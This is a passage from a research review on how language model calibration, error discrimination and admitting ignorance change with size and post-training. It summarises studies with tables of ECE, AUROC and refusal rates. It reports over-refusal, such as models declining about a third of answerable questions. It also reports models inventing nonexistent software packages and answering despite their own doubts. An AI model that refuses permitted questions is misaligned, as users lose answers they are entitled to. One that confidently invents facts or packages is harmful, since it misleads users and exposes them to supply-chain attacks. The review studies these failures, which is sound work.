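| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 | 42.9% | 0.412 | 0.495 |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 | 59.0% | 0.389 | 0.537 |
| 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.581 |
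| 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.629 |

Calibration error fell from 0.497 to 0.023 because the larger models were right more often. The drop doesn't show that they became better at judging their own uncertainty, since the median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tests.

A model's ECE can improve with scale even if its confidence never distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model writes "90%" after every answer. Its ECE is 0.02, which is excellent, on a test where it is right 88% of the time, but 0.50 on a harder test where it is right 40% of the time. Its AUROC is 0.5 on both tests because its confidence never varies. If successively larger versions of this model score 60%, 75% and 88% on the same test, their ECE falls from 0.30 to 0.15 to 0.02, and a chart of these figures would seem to show calibration emerging with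 scale. At 97% accuracy, ECE rises to 0.07 because the model is now underconfident. The Brier score also improves with accuracy alone, from 0.49 at 40% accuracy to 0.11 at 88%.

OpenAI's GPT-4o comes close to this pattern in *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025). It answered 90% of questions correctly on an easy trivia test, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.071, and 35% on the much harder SimpleQA, with an ECE of 0.450. Its confidence dropped on the harder test, but by much less than its accuracy did.

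Chhikara then gave GPT-4o the same hard questions as multiple choice with four options. Accuracy doubled to 73% and ECE fell to 0.037. When a model is overconfident throughout, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding accuracy and ECE gives a rough estimate of average confidence. For GPT-4o this is about 80% without the options and at most 77% with them, so nearly all of the improvement in ECE came from the extra right answers.

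Shen also showed that a simple correction can give a weak model a low ECE. Temperature scaling is not enough for the weakest models, because it pulls a stated confidence of 90% down towards 50% but never below. Qwen2.5's smallest version was right on only 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions, so temperature scaling could not bring its ECE below 0.5 − 0.224 = 0.276, and it ended at 0.283. Platt scaling, a slightly more flexible correction, can also shift all the confidence scores up or down. After Shen fitted it on 200 questions, the ECE of the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on ARC-Challenge fell from 0.687 to 0.030. This is lower than the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3's uncorrected ECE of 0.068, but the small model still answered only about a quarter of the questions correctly. Its AUROC remained at 0.516, since a correction that preserves the order of the scores cannot change AUROC.

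AUROC never passed 0.66 for any of Shen's models. It rose with size in the Qwen2.5 family, so the larger models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better, but still poorly. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 answered 89% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly, but its AUROC was 0.509, almost exactly chance. On TruthfulQA, where it was much less accurate and much worse calibrated, its AUROC was 0.640.

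### Eighty models on one test

Shen's models are small, and larger ones might behave differently. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, by Tao, Dong and colleagues, covers 80 models, from 0.6 to 671 billion parameters. All of them took MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test with about 12,000 questions on subjects from law to physics. The prompt asked for a short analysis, an answer, a confidence score from 0 to 100 and, where the model was unsure, hedging in words. Tao and colleagues took three measures of confidence from each response:

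- **Token probability** is the average probability of the tokens in the response. It covers the explanation as well as the answer, so it partly reflects how predictable the wording is.
- **Stated confidence** is the number that the model writes.
- **Hedging** is a score that a second model, Llama 4 Maverick, assigns after reading the response with the number removed. Phrases such as "probably" or "I'm not sure" lower it.

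Tao and colleagues concluded that larger models generally give more reliable confidence estimates, contrary to what Guo and colleagues had found for image classifiers. The best evidence on size comes from the Qwen3 family, whose members had similar training. The table gives results for the post-trained versions without extended reasoning. For the last column, the researchers replaced stated confidence with output consistency, sampling ten more answers to each question and counting how many agreed with the original.

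| Parameters | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | Accuracy plus ECE | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, output consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 24.8% | 0.663 | 0.91 | 0.526 | 0.628 |
| 1.7 billion | 39.9% | 0.499 | 0.90 | 0.584 | 0.698 |
| 4 billion | 52.9% | 0.370 | 0.90 | 0.691 | 0.735 |
| 8 billion | 58.7% | 0.320 | 0.91 | 0.712 | 0.734 |
| 14 billion | 63.2% | 0.266 | 0.90 | 0.704 | 0.768 |
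| 32 billion | 69.7% | 0.228 | 0.93 | 0.689 | 0.817 |

ECE falls by two thirds as the models get larger, but the sum of accuracy and ECE stays between 0.90 and 0.93, so average confidence was probably about 90% at every size. Shen's explanation also fits these models, which are from a newer family and were evaluated on a different test.

The AUROC of stated confidence, which measures how well confidence separates correct from incorrect answers, is close to chance in the smallest model, rises to 0.71 at 8 billion parameters and then stops improving. The AUROC of output consistency continues to rise, reaching 0.82 at 32 billion. Larger Qwen3 models therefore carry more information about which of their answers are wrong, but beyond 8 billion parameters their stated confidence does not reflect the increase.

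The hedging measure showed the reverse trend, with an AUROC of 0.76 in the smallest model and 0.71 in the largest. Tao and colleagues traced this to small models failing to follow the instructions. The second model gave their muddled responses low confidence, and many of those responses were wrong, so the measure was detecting muddled writing rather than doubt. Formatting failures also affect the other measures. The researchers dropped responses when they could not extract both an answer and a confidence, which removed 17% of responses on average and up to 5,000 for the smallest Qwen3 model. If models are also more likely to be wrong when they ignore the format, dropping these responses makes small models look more capable than they are.

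In this study, extended reasoning improved confidence estimates more than size did. When Qwen3's 4-billion-parameter model reasoned at length before answering, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.78 and an ECE of 0.165. The 32-billion-parameter model, answering without extended reasoning, had an AUROC of 0.69 and an ECE of 0.228. The small model also got more questions right with extended reasoning, so part of its lower ECE again comes from accuracy.

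### Do better models spot more of their own errors?

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, separated calibration from discrimination more directly. They gave 14 chat models five multiple-choice tests and used the probability each model assigned to its chosen letter as its confidence. More accurate models had higher AUROC (a correlation of 0.83). Falcon 7B was right 29% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.52, while GPT-4 Turbo was right 87% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.86. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was only −0.21 and not statistically significant.

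On this basis, Plaut and colleagues expect better models to predict their own errors better without becoming better calibrated. The discrimination result is much firmer than the calibration result. With only 14 models, a correlation of −0.21 could easily come from a true value anywhere between about −0.67 and +0.36, a range that includes a substantial improvement in calibration. If calibration error really is flat, the letter probabilities of these overconfident models must rise about as fast as their accuracy, unlike the stated confidence in Shen's study, which did not change.

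A smaller model can match a larger one in both accuracy and AUROC. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters and the newer Llama 3 with 8 billion were both right about 58% of the time, and their AUROCs were 0.69 and 0.71. Meta's newer training recipe made up for a ninefold difference in parameters. Models with similar accuracy can also differ in AUROC. Four other models that were right between 67% and 69% of the time had AUROCs ranging from 0.60 to 0.76. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) reports a difference between two models that both have 14 billion parameters. On a scale where 0 means a model cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, Qwen1.5 scored 0.21, and Qwen2.5 scored 0.90 before any special training.

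*Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) questions whether a model's size affects how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The study tested five models, from the 3-billion-parameter Ministral up to GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1, using P(True) and eight other ways of scoring answers. The larger models were more accurate, but the models' best AUROCs fell within a narrow range. With P(True) alone, GPT-4.1 had a higher AUROC than Ministral on TruthfulQA (0.71 against 0.57) but a slightly lower one on a general knowledge test (0.62 against 0.67) and a medical test (0.64 against 0.65). GPT-4.1 was about twice as accurate as Ministral on all three tests.

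This study is a useful corrective, but it compares five models from five different families, so any effect of size is mixed up with differences in training. Its results also depend partly on chance because it picks the best of nine scoring methods for each model. The more basic problem is that the models are judging different mistakes. GPT-4.1 gets the easier questions right, so its errors are on harder ones, while Ministral's include many simple blunders. The cross-judging experiment by Kadavath and colleagues showed that smaller models' mistakes are easier to recognise, so an equal AUROC could hide better monitoring in the larger model.

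Differences in ability are hard to correct for when comparing models' self-knowledge. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) notes that how well a model's confidence separates right from wrong answers depends heavily on its ability at the task, so a difference in AUROC may reflect ability rather than self-knowledge. The cross-judging experiment held the answers fixed and varied only the judge, and larger judges did better. But a model judging another model's answers uses its knowledge of the subject, so this result shows only that larger models are better at judging answers. That is enough for the claim about size, whose main argument is that spotting a mistake draws on the same knowledge as avoiding it, but it doesn't show humility in the sense of self-knowledge.

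AUROC, which here measures how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, is hard to estimate for very accurate models. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) gave five OpenAI models the same 108 diagnostic choices. GPT-5.5 made no mistakes, so its AUROC could not be calculated. Among the others, GPT-5 had the highest AUROC (0.92), but GPT-4.1 nano did better than the larger and more accurate GPT-4.1 mini (0.87 against 0.79). When a model makes few mistakes on a short test, its AUROC depends on a handful of answers, so gaps of this size are weak evidence of a real difference between models.

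### What size does for calibration and for discrimination

Among post-trained models, larger ones usually have lower ECE. *BAS* (2026) found this trend among models of known size, with a lot of variation between them. But *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) compared neighbouring sizes within families of models that answer questions about medical images, and the larger model was better calibrated in 8 of 15 comparisons and worse calibrated in 7. Even where average calibration improves, it may improve more for some kinds of question than others. In several of the model families in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026), calibration varied more between kinds of question as size increased, perhaps because larger models improve faster in some subjects than in others.

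The downward trend in ECE is weak evidence of humility, because rising accuracy accounts for most of it in Shen's study and Tao et al.'s, the two where this can be checked. Lower ECE also doesn't prevent overconfidence on questions that are hard for the largest models, where accuracy drops and confidence stays high. When *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* held accuracy constant, the larger models had worse Brier scores.

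The 2022 results for base models are harder to explain by a fixed level of confidence. That would have made their calibration worst on the hardest tasks in BIG Bench, but Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable relation between calibration error and accuracy across the tasks. The probabilities that the base models assigned to answer letters apparently fell as the questions got harder. This difference between base and post-trained models may come from post-training, from how confidence was measured, or from both, and comparing models of different sizes cannot show which.

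The evidence that size helps is stronger for discrimination, but uneven. In models below about 2 billion parameters, numerical stated confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination often improves from there to about 8 billion parameters. Beyond that, the trend depends on the confidence signal. In Qwen3, discrimination levelled off for stated confidence but not for output consistency. *SELFDOUBT* (2026), which scores confidence by the amount of hedging and checking in a model's written reasoning, reports an AUROC of 0.77 for Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters and 0.84 for GPT-OSS with 120 billion, though the models come from different developers.

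These results are weak evidence about the largest current models. *Metacognition in LLMs* (July 2026), a survey, acknowledges that self-monitoring may emerge with size. But it cautions that the evidence comes mostly from models with fewer than 9 billion parameters or commercial models of undisclosed size, and that different studies used different tasks. It also reports that in some families of reasoning models, the smallest member was the best at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. One proposed reason is that larger models write longer chains of reasoning, which improve their answers but are harder for them to assess, although the study behind that idea used only puzzles about manipulating digits.

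## Admitting ignorance in models of different sizes

Better discrimination in larger models doesn't show that they decline more often when they should. Testing this requires measuring how often a model declines questions it cannot answer and how often it declines questions it can answer.

Most of these tests use questions that no model could answer, such as questions about invented things. This makes models of different sizes easier to compare, because the same questions are unanswerable for all of them, while mistakes on ordinary questions vary from model to model. But spotting an unanswerable question may depend on knowing the subject well rather than on judging the limits of one's own knowledge.

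### Fewer evasions, more wrong answers

The best-known early result was discouraging. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, classified about 4.2 million responses from 32 models as correct, incorrect or avoidant. The models came from OpenAI's GPT series, Meta's LLaMA series and BLOOM, an open scientific project. The tasks included adding numbers of up to 100 digits, solving anagrams and naming the largest city within a given distance of another.

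Later GPT models were right more often, but they also avoided fewer questions, and wrong answers replaced much of that avoidance. By GPT-4, avoidance had almost disappeared. The models also rarely avoided many more questions as difficulty increased, although they made more errors.

To separate the effect of size from that of post-training, the researchers plotted base models and post-trained models separately against the computation used to train them. Post-trained models avoided far fewer questions than base models did. Among the base models, those trained with more computation gave more right answers but also considerably more wrong ones. Suppose a small base model gets 10% of questions right, gets 30% wrong and avoids 60%, while a large one gets 30% right, gets 50% wrong and avoids 20%. The large model is more accurate, but when it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer 71%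 of the time, compared with 33% for the small model.

The fall in avoidance is weaker evidence of lost humility than it seems, because Zhou and colleagues counted any response that was not an answer as avoidance, and in base models this was mostly text that did not address the question. A small model that continues "Add 3913 and 92" with more exercises, for example, is not admitting ignorance. Larger base models are better at producing text in the form of an answer, and nothing in pretraining teaches them to withhold guesses. In the post-trained models, avoidance shifted towards explicit admissions of ignorance, but inconsistently, and not by enough to offset the overall fall.

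### Six reasons not to answer

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, ran a broader test of post-trained models. They gathered 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones, and tested 20 models. A question could be unanswerable for any of six reasons:

- nobody knows the answer;
- the question assumes something false;
- the answer has changed since the model's training;
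- the answer depends on personal opinion;
- the background information lacks a necessary detail;
- the question itself is unclear.

One of the researchers' example questions is how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, with the dog's weight left out. They made some of the mathematics and science questions by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary problems. A Llama model then labeled whether each response declined to answer, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

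Kirichenko and colleagues compared Meta's Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that the average rate of declining unanswerable questions hardly changed over this fiftyfold increase in size. Of all the models they tested, GPT-4o and Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 had the best averages.

An average over such different questions can hide gains and losses that cancel out. More accurate models declined more often on mathematics problems with missing information, but less often on questions whose answers had changed since training, perhaps because they remembered the outdated answers better. The flat average shows that larger models do not decline more often overall, but size may still help with particular kinds of question.

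Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced the rate of declining to answer by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science, the subjects such training targets. When one of the models reasoned for longer, its accuracy rose, but it declined no more often on one dataset and less often on another. It often made up the missing information and then solved the problem.

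The models expressed more doubt in their written reasoning than in their final answers, so they often raised the problem and then answered anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concluded that reasoning models register internally that a problem is unsolvable but fail to say so. In the tests of 80 models described earlier, extended reasoning made stated confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. If both findings hold generally, reasoning makes models better at judging when they might be wrong but worse at acting on that judgment.

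### Impossible programs and imaginary packages

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, looked for the kinds of question on which size does help. They wrote 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil and 91 similar requests that were solvable, and gave them to 17 open models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters. The impossible requests fell into three groups:

- **Theoretical impossibilities.** A request might ask for a program that breaks a mathematical limit or meets two contradictory requirements.
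- **Plausible but nonexistent things.** A request might name a software package, file or language feature that sounds real but isn't. Packages are ready-made pieces of code that programmers download from public registries, such as npm for JavaScript.
- **Misspellings and similar traps.** A request might misspell the name of a real package, or change a classic problem so that the textbook solution is wrong.

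A language model judged the 6,137 responses and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138. Any code that relied on something nonexistent or impossible counted as a hallucination, even if it came with a warning. Of the responses to impossible requests, 54% were hallucinations and 31% were refusals. Most of the rest handled the request sensibly without refusing, for example by correcting a misspelled name. The models wrongly refused only one of the 1,547 solvable requests, so they were not refusing indiscriminately.

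The table gives the hallucination rate by size.

| Size of model | Number of models | All impossible requests | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible but nonexistent things | JavaScript and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 4 | 77% | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 8 | 51% | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 5 | 40% | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Larger models were much better at spotting theoretical impossibilities (a strong correlation with size, −0.71). For plausible but nonexistent things, the correlation was weaker (−0.47) and could be due to chance. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model at 671 billion parameters, invented code for all 22 requests that named nonexistent JavaScript or Rust packages. When asked to use the made-up package "dotenv-vault-lite", it supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip.

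Such inventions are dangerous because an attacker can register the made-up name and fill the package with malicious code. Models also invent packages when nobody suggests a name. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected almost 200,000 responses from five recent models to programming questions and checked the packages they mentioned against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the mentions were of packages that did not exist, about the same rate as for the best commercial models of 2024. The five models had 104 invented names in common.

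The size groups in the table also differ in age and numerical precision. The four smallest models date from 2023 and 2024, and the five largest from 2025 and 2026. To save memory, Dasu and colleagues ran every model with up to 32 billion parameters in a compressed form that stores each parameter less precisely, and ran the larger ones at full precision. Better training and higher precision may therefore explain part of the trend.

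Dasu and colleagues consider their cleanest comparison to be between two OpenAI models, gpt-oss with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, which share a training recipe. Both hallucinated on 46% of the impossible requests. The larger one was slightly better on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) and no better on nonexistent things (80% against 79%), even though it alone ran at full precision. But in the same data, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder improved with size, hallucinating on 69% of impossible requests with 7 billion parameters and on 37% with 32 billion. Both versions date from 2024 and ran in compressed form, so neither age nor precision can explain the gain.

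### Why reasoning cannot reveal a missing package

One of the impossible requests is for a program that counts exactly how many different values have appeared in a stream of data, using a fixed amount of memory however many values there are. A model can work out that no such program exists, because a program with fixed memory has a fixed number of possible states, but it needs a separate state for each set of values that may have appeared so far. If the stream can contain n different values, there are 2ⁿ such sets.

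Suppose two different sets shared a state. Some value would belong to only one of them. If that value arrived next, the count should stay the same for the set that contains it and rise by one for the other. But the program would do the same thing in both cases, so it would give a wrong count in at least one. Giving each of 2ⁿ sets its own state takes n bits of memory, so a kilobyte (8,192 bits) is not enough once the stream can contain more than 8,192 different values.

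That argument requires only general knowledge about computing, which larger models have more of and can use better. No similar argument works for the invented Rust package "serde_ultra". Serde is a popular Rust package and "ultra" is a common suffix, but no fact about either implies that nobody has published the combination. Whether a name is in a registry is an arbitrary fact, so a model must either remember it or look it up. Misspellings of real packages are easier to catch because they differ from a name that the model knows well. The models mistook 14% of these misspellings for real packages, compared with 94% of the invented JavaScript packages.

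A model can still notice that a name is unfamiliar, but this is weaker evidence that the package does not exist if the model remembers fewer real packages. Suppose developers ask about 1,000 packages, of which 100 do not exist, and the model never mistakes an invented name for one it knows. If it remembers 99% of the real packages, it will find 109 names unfamiliar, and 92% of those will be invented. If it remembers only half, it will find 550 names unfamiliar, and only 18% will be invented. In both cases, the model could show humility by truthfully responding that it does not recognise the name, without proof that the package is missing.

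Detecting unfamiliar names is closer to self-knowledge than spotting a mathematical impossibility, and it is where size helped least. MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion parameters, did much better than the rest, hallucinating on only 31% of the requests for nonexistent things. It also reasoned at great length, and on 28 of the 361 requests, including 8 solvable ones, it used up its output allowance without giving an answer. Long reasoning may have given it more chances to detect that it had no information about a package. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, hallucinated on 68% of all impossible requests, so reasoning alone does not explain the result.

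In 19% of the hallucinations, the response warned that the task might be impossible or the package might not exist, but supplied the code anyway. These warnings appeared in 4% of the hallucinations from the two oldest models and 29% of those from the three best. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models first learn to detect a suspect request and only later learn to refuse it. This fits the distinction between monitoring and control, but the evidence is tentative because the judge matched human labels on this kind of detail only 67% of the time.

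The wording of a question also affects whether a model uses what it detects. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made more than 60,000 names of nonexistent things, such as "Battle for Wagner", by recombining parts of real names. They kept only names that never appeared in a text collection of more than two trillion tokens. Six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters gave false information 16% of the time when asked whether such a thing existed, but 33% of the time when asked what it meant. Asking what something means assumes that it exists, and the models often accepted that assumption.

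### Unfamiliar things that do exist

In the study by Dasu and colleagues, saying that a package does not exist is a correct response. A model that denied the existence of everything unfamiliar would do well on those requests, but it would be wrong about anything created after its training. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, tested for this mistake with the video game Minecraft. They wrote 300 questions about features that the game's public wiki had not yet covered in March 2025, and 700 about features it had covered. A model counted as humble only if it admitted that it lacked the information.

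One question was how much protection copper horse armour gives. The correct answer is 4 points, but the documents given to the models listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour. Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, answered that the documents did not contain this information. Qwen3, with 32 billion parameters and extended reasoning, answered that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and would give 0 points. When given no documents, Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, answered 8.

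Across 27 models, larger ones answered the ordinary questions more accurately, with a correlation of 0.60. Neither size nor release date was significantly linked to how often models admitted not knowing an answer. When models had no documents, turning on extended reasoning made 8 of the 13 that allow it admit ignorance less often, by 14 percentage points on average, and made none admit it more often. Most of the lost admissions became denials that the thing asked about existed. For example, a model might go through the kinds of armour it remembers from a game, find no copper and conclude that there is none, mistaking a gap in its memory for a fact about the game. However, the finding about reasoning changes when denials are scored as admissions.

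### Size within one family

Comparing models of different sizes within one model family comes closest to isolating the effect of size. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes such comparisons among models that answer questions about the inside of a home from video, as a household robot might. It pairs 1,636 answerable questions with 1,636 that a robot should decline, such as a question about "the white cabinet" in a room with several white cabinets. People recognised 91% of the questions to decline, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recognised 43%.

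The table shows results for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL family. For each model, Wu and colleagues report the share of unanswerable questions it declined and its precision, the share of its refusals that were justified. These two figures determine the share of answerable questions it wrongly declined, because there were equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

| Parameters | Declined, unanswerable | Declined, answerable | Unanswerable, with extended reasoning | Answerable, with extended reasoning |
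|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 23.6% | 11.9% | 25.6% | 8.6% |
| 4 billion | 27.9% | 6.7% | 27.1% | 6.1% |
| 8 billion | 33.9% | 7.5% | 27.0% | 5.3% |
| 32 billion | 31.3% | 4.5% | 21.7% | 2.0% |

Without extended reasoning, the larger models declined more selectively. The gap between the two rates grew from 12 percentage points at 2 billion parameters to 26 at 8 billion, then stopped growing. The Qwen3 text models followed a similar pattern, and the discrimination of their stated confidence also levelled off at about 8 billion. Size therefore helped somewhat in this family, but even the best version failed to decline two thirds of the questions it should have declined. With extended reasoning, the largest model declined fewer questions of both kinds than any smaller one.

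Wu and colleagues also gave a 7-billion-parameter model from the older Qwen2.5-VL family an explicit instruction about when to decline. The share of unanswerable questions it declined rose from 29% to 76%, a far bigger change than any produced by size. But the share of answerable questions it declined also rose, from about 9% to 58%. The gap between the two rates barely changed, so the instruction made the model more willing to decline but no better at choosing when to do so.

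Larger models are better than smaller ones at admitting ignorance in the Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen3-VL families, but not in the Llama models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested, nor overall in the gpt-oss pair. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that three sizes of FLAN-T5, an older Google model family, never declined an unanswerable question. The gains all appear in Alibaba's models, so they may partly reflect how that company trains them.

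### Different families at the same size

Meng and colleagues tested nine open models with 0.25 to 24 billion parameters on 1,080 questions. Most were ordinary quiz questions, and 213 concerned invented things or left out information needed to answer them. The prompt told each model to label its response as an answer, an admission that it did not know, or a refusal on safety grounds. These are the results for five of the models.

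| Model | Parameters | Declined, unanswerable | Declined, answerable | Correct, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 81% | 33% | 28% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 11% | 0.1% | 41% |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 100% | 36% | 34% |
| Qwen3.5 | 9 billion | 92% | 6% | 48% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 24 billion | 94% | 4% | 44% |

The smallest model in the table declined unanswerable questions seven times as often as Llama 3, which has nearly three times as many parameters. Yet Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 were also too cautious, each declining about a third of the questions that had answers. Some of that caution may have been appropriate, because a model should decline a question if it doesn't know the answer. The test did not measure how many of the declined questions each model would have got right.

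The high scores on unanswerable questions may also overstate how well the models recognise their own ignorance. Meng and colleagues trained a simple program that uses only the letters and words in a question, and it distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.98. A model could therefore decline by recognising the style of an invented question without noticing any gap in its own knowledge. A shorter version of the prompt also raised Llama 3's rate of declining unanswerable questions from 11% to 73%, with a small loss of accuracy.

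Models of similar size also differed greatly in other tests. In Jung and Gonen's test, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters gave false information about nonexistent things 7% of the time, compared with 73% for Gemma 3 with 12 billion. In the programming study, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters hallucinated on 29% of impossible requests, compared with 68% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill with 32 billion. That difference is larger than the one between the smallest and largest size groups. Commercial models of undisclosed size also vary widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 1% of the unanswerable robot questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 43%.

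Something other than size has a large effect in these comparisons, and training is the most likely explanation. *Abstain-R1* (2026) found that models did not get steadily better at declining to answer as they grew, and that a 3-billion-parameter model trained for the study to decline matched or beat much larger ones. Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 have almost the same number of parameters, and both answered without extended reasoning. Qwen3 declined 36% of answerable questions, while Qwen3.5 declined only 6% and was more accurate, yet still declined 92% of unanswerable questions. Size cannot explain that improvement, but the comparison does not show which of Alibaba's changes produced it.

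## The same model before and after post-training

A base model and the assistant built from it have the same architecture, number of parameters and pretraining, which researchers can rarely hold constant when comparing models of different sizes. If the assistant's confidence matches its accuracy less closely than the base model's did, the cause is either post-training or how the researchers asked the questions. It is hard to ask both models in the same way. A base model continues text, so researchers usually give it text that reads like an exam page, while an assistant is trained to respond to a user's message.

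### From GPT-4 to open models

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, released in March 2023, compares the model's calibration before and after post-training. Both tests used part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and took the probability of each answer letter as the model's confidence. The base model's confidence generally matched its accuracy, but after post-training the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 to 0.074. OpenAI did not analyse the cause. The two versions did equally well, on average, on the multiple-choice exam questions OpenAI tried, so post-training worsened calibration without reducing ability. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and RLHF brought a large improvement.

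*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* repeated the MMLU test on six open models whose base and assistant versions are both public. The researchers ran each assistant twice, once with the base model's exam-style prompt and once in the chat format that users get.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, assistant in chat format | ECE, base | ECE, assistant with exam prompt | ECE, assistant in chat format |
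|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

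Calibration got worse in all six models even with the exam-style prompt, so the chat format explains only a small part of the loss. Within each family the larger model lost less, mostly because it made fewer errors rather than because size protected its calibration. For both Gemma models, the assistant's accuracy and ECE add up to about 1, so the assistant must have given its chosen letter a probability of nearly 100% on almost every question. At that confidence, ECE nearly equals the error rate, which is lower for larger models.

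*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that on the harder MMLU-Pro test, post-training raised the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3's accuracy only from 27.9% to 29.8%, while its ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.64. Its average confidence must therefore have risen from roughly 28% to roughly 94%, far more than the gain in accuracy justified.

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) extended the GPT-4 comparison to up to 20 models and looked at how the probabilities were spread. Many assistants put nearly all the probability on one letter, question after question, which makes the probabilities useless for deciding which answers to check, even where ECE is low. Mistral's models were an exception and kept a wider spread after post-training.

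### What raters and reward models favour

RLHF is a likely cause of overconfident wording, because it trains the model on people's preferences. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared the wording of answers from three stages of OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The base and supervised versions produced more hedges, such as "I think it's", than emphatic phrases, such as "I'm certain". The RLHF version produced more emphatic phrases than hedges.

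The researchers then had an open reward model, which is trained to predict raters' choices, score the openings of answers to questions about capital cities. Plain openings scored highest, averaging 4.03, compared with 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. A model that merely learns to drop its hedges will sound confident, because readers do not treat a plain statement as neutral. In an experiment with 25 people, participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones.

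The human choices used to train reward models show a much milder bias against hedging. In the datasets studied, hedges appeared in 4.47% of the responses that raters preferred and 5.02% of those they rejected. Raters may have had a good reason, since hedged answers are probably wrong more often, and these percentages do not adjust for correctness. But the reward model penalised the hedge itself, before any answer had appeared.

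In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added random confidence scores to responses so that confidence did not depend on quality. They took pairs of responses, one better and one worse, and made two copies of each response, one with a high confidence score (7 to 10) and one with a low score (0 to 3). The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, whether the response was the better or the worse of its pair.

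Leng and colleagues also compared models before and after training with such rewards. Supervised versions spread their stated confidence over much of the scale, while versions after preference training mostly stated confidence near the top. On six tests, reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model generally raised accuracy but also raised ECE and lowered AUROC, so stated confidence became more inflated and separated right answers from wrong ones less well. Correcting the reward model's bias lowered ECE and raised AUROC, which is good evidence that the bias causes at least part of the overconfidence.

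### Whether supervised fine-tuning also does harm

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute miscalibration to the training objective. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the log loss of pretraining, which rewards calibration. Preference training and reinforcement learning use other objectives, which do not correct overconfidence.

Researchers compared calibration in three models from one lineage: Mistral's 7-billion-parameter base model, a version of it after supervised fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned version after further training with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model to make preferred responses more likely than rejected ones, without a separate reward model. Only the DPO version was badly miscalibrated when they measured confidence by the consistency of 50 answers to each question.

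*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports a contrary result: in its tests, supervised fine-tuning alone made open models overconfident on MMLU. Both results can be right, because the log-loss argument covers only questions that resemble the training text, and helpful chat replies are not much like an exam. The studies also measured confidence differently. The MMLU test used the probabilities of answer letters, while Nakkiran and colleagues counted sampled answers.

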